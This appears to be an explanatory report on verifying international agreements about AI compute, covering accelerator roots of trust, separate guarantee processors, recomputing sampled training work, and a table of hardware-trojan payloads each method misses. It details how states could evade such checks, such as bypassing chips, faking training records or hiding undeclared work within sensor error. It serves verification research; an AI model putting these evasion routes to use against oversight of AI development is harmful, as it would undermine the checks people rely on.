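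The United Kingdom and Norway began studying nuclear inspections together in 2007. In a practice inspection in 2009, Norway played the nuclear-armed state, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the weapon material. The two countries also built an information barrier together from simple parts, so that neither side depended on a design it didn't understand. Even with a joint design, whoever last held the finished device could have altered it, so inspectors still need to select devices at random.

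Kütt and Glaser (2019) simplified the electronics much further in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. It has about 3,500 transistors, with features about 8 micrometres wide, large enough to see under an ordinary optical microscope. The design's age also makes it easier to trust, because nobody in 1975 had a reason to rig that processor to cheat at a warhead inspection.

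However, a chip with an old design may be newly made. A state could build a new processor with a trojan and print a 1970s label on it, much as counterfeiters relabel chips for profit. Inspectors would still have to open a sample, though this is quick and cheap for chips of this size.

Such a slow processor is fast enough for radiation measurements but not for the data flowing through an AI cluster. Baker and colleagues put the traffic at around 100 gigabytes a second for a connection between servers and terabytes a second between accelerators. States that want to borrow the idea therefore have to find a part of the checking that a simple chip can do.

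### Relying on the accelerator's own root of trust

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, examined how states could verify compliance with rules on AI that uses thousands of accelerators for months. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and considers the possibility that a government directs its chip designers, foundries and cloud companies to cheat together. They describe six ways to verify compliance. One uses security features in the accelerators, two use separate devices, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

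The built-in features are attractive mainly because they can report exactly what code and data an accelerator used, while every outside method has to infer it. Much of the technology is also already in the chips. States could reduce the manufacturer's role as referee by having the verifier approve firmware instead. The two sides could also work out the reference hashes together by emulating a correct start-up on a system that keeps the owner's software secret.

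None of this deals with a trojan in the silicon, and the researchers are pessimistic about the security of current chips even without one. They cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's roots of trust and confidential-computing features. Experts told them that chip companies rarely pay leading outside laboratories to attack their products and are reluctant to give up speed for security. Flaws in silicon usually can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

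Inserting a trojan at a foundry may be riskier for the attacker than the technical evidence suggests, because employees could expose it. An interviewee with manufacturing experience said that changing the masks of an existing chip normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so many employees would know. Dorschel and colleagues argue that one person with access to the layout file can make the change. Both could be right, since a change made before the foundry produces the masks needs no later approval. A whistleblower programme would work better against changes to existing masks than against changes made to the layout file before the masks are produced.

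### Adding a simple verification chip

A separate chip can monitor the accelerator from outside. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes attaching an openly designed "guarantee processor" to each accelerator, inside an enclosure that shows or responds to tampering. In the strongest version, all traffic between the accelerator and the network passes through this processor, which keeps its own record of what goes in and out, so the accelerator's internal circuits matter less.

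The guarantee processor can be much smaller than the accelerator, and a verifier could ask for it to be made with an older manufacturing process so that it is easier to inspect. Puschner and colleagues needed only 34 hours to image their 90-nanometre test chip. A designer could also leave out the one pair of indistinguishable cells in its library.

Chips made on old processes are slow, however. If the chip recorded a thousandth of a server's 100 gigabytes per second of traffic, it would have to handle 100 megabytes per second, which is realistic. The parts that receive the full stream and pick out the sample would still have to be fast and modern, and a trojan in them could leave out the revealing data. The verifier also has to work out from the recorded traffic whether the cluster ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. If the accelerators encrypt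 their traffic, the owner also has to share the keys.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs who can't agree on one chip use two, with each bloc designing and making its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every message passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A back door in one is then useless unless the other has a matching one. Countries outside the blocs can also trust the result, provided the blocs don't collude. They estimate the extra cost at perhaps 10% of the accelerator's price, compared with 5% for a single processor.

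Both sides still have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. The authors suggest nesting several enclosures made by different blocs. Each bloc could also stop the other's computers with a trojan that makes one processor's output differ on command, which would lock the device. And matching outputs don't prevent a processor from leaking secrets through its power consumption.

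The factories also need to be monitored. Aarne and Petrie propose that chipmaking machines accept a new design only with an international body's approval, and that someone other than the manufacturer test the finished chips. Each bloc would also keep an observer on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds export controls on chipmaking equipment, so that inspectors have fewer countries to inspect.

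Supporters like the separate chip because its makers can put security ahead of speed and can add it to existing accelerators. The weak point is the connection between the chip and the accelerator. An owner might disconnect a retrofitted chip or run a cable around it, and a corrupt accelerator could send it false readings. Petrie and Aarne note that building the guarantee processor into the accelerator's own die would make it harder to bypass but harder for outsiders to audit. It would also mean that the foundry the verifier suspects makes the guarantee processor.

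### Recomputing samples on hardware from other makers

The verifier can also check the work instead of the chip, and Baker and colleagues describe how to do this for AI training. The owner saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code used in between. The verifier picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the calculations on other hardware and compares the results with the saved weights. As with samples of chips, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of catching a fault present in 1% of the intervals. If the training run has 10,000 intervals, these checks take 3% of the original computing work.

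The verifier, who needs correct results, supplies and guards the hardware that repeats the work, while the owner, who needs secrecy, controls what information leaves the room. Human auditors who see intermediate results could still carry secrets out. According to Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues (2025) go as far as physically isolating volunteer auditors.

The second set of hardware should come from a different maker. If the verifier repeats the work on the same model of accelerator, a trojan in that model may produce the same wrong answer twice. The owner would have to convert the code to run on the other hardware. Simulating the original accelerator in software is practical only for tiny tests, since one interviewee estimated that it takes about 10,000 times the normal computation.

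Chips from different makers rarely give identical results, because they add numbers in different orders and round differently. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds the sum to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. The verifier has to tolerate such differences, and an attacker can try to hide a small change among them.

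Different brands of chip can also come from the same foundry. Taiwan's TSMC makes accelerators for NVIDIA, AMD and Google, so someone with enough access there could in principle tamper with all three. Baker and colleagues claim only that comparing suppliers can reveal back doors that weren't coordinated between them. Rival states might get a more independent check by comparing chips from each other's industries, such as an American design made in Taiwan and a Chinese design made in China.

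A correct recalculation shows that the declared result follows from the declared inputs, but the owner might have constructed a false training record that passes the spot checks. Researchers have proposed further tests to detect this, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which would be enough.

It also does not reveal work that the owner never declared. To detect that, the verifier has to use power meters or other sensors to estimate how much work the accelerators could have done, then compare the estimate with the total declared work. If the estimate is accurate to 5%, an owner of 10,000 accelerators could hide the work of 500.

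### Trojans that each option leaves open

The table shows how the three options would perform against the trojan payloads that matter most for an AI agreement. The entries are based on how the options work, since nobody has tested these options against trojans in real accelerators. The entries also assume that the verification chip and the verifier's own hardware are clean.

| Payload in the accelerator | Its own root of trust | Separate verification chip | Recomputed samples |
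|---|---|---|---|
| False usage counter | Missed | Exposed, if the chip keeps its own count from the traffic | Missed without power readings or similar evidence |
| Hidden operating mode | Missed | Exposed only if it changes the recorded traffic | Exposed only if it changes a sampled result |
| Secretly replaced weights | Missed | Probably missed, because the correct weights go in | Exposed if a sampled result changes by more than rounding |
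| Leaked device key | Missed | Matters little, but the verification chip's own key must stay secret | Irrelevant, because the check needs no signature |
| Leaked model weights | Missed | Possibly exposed on monitored links, missed by radio or power consumption | Missed |
| Sabotaged results | Missed | Probably missed | Exposed if it affects sampled work |

The verification chip and the recomputed samples cover different gaps, so Baker and colleagues suggest using several methods together. Neither would detect a trojan that leaks a model's weights by radio. The owner can guard against this by shielding the building, and has good reason to, because it owns the weights.

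### How soon states could have such hardware

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a guarantee processor to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older accelerators would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that, so a manufacturer that started in late 2026 would complete the change between about 2030 and 2034. Retrofitted chips could arrive sooner, and Petrie and Aarne wanted them ready for large-scale use by 2027.

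States can start before millions of verifiable chips exist. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that even prototype quantities of internationally verifiable hardware would be useful, for instance to run tests of a model's capabilities that several countries can check. A small cluster could also repeat samples of training work. Two states could try this with accelerators they already own and measure how much results differ between untampered hardware from different makers.
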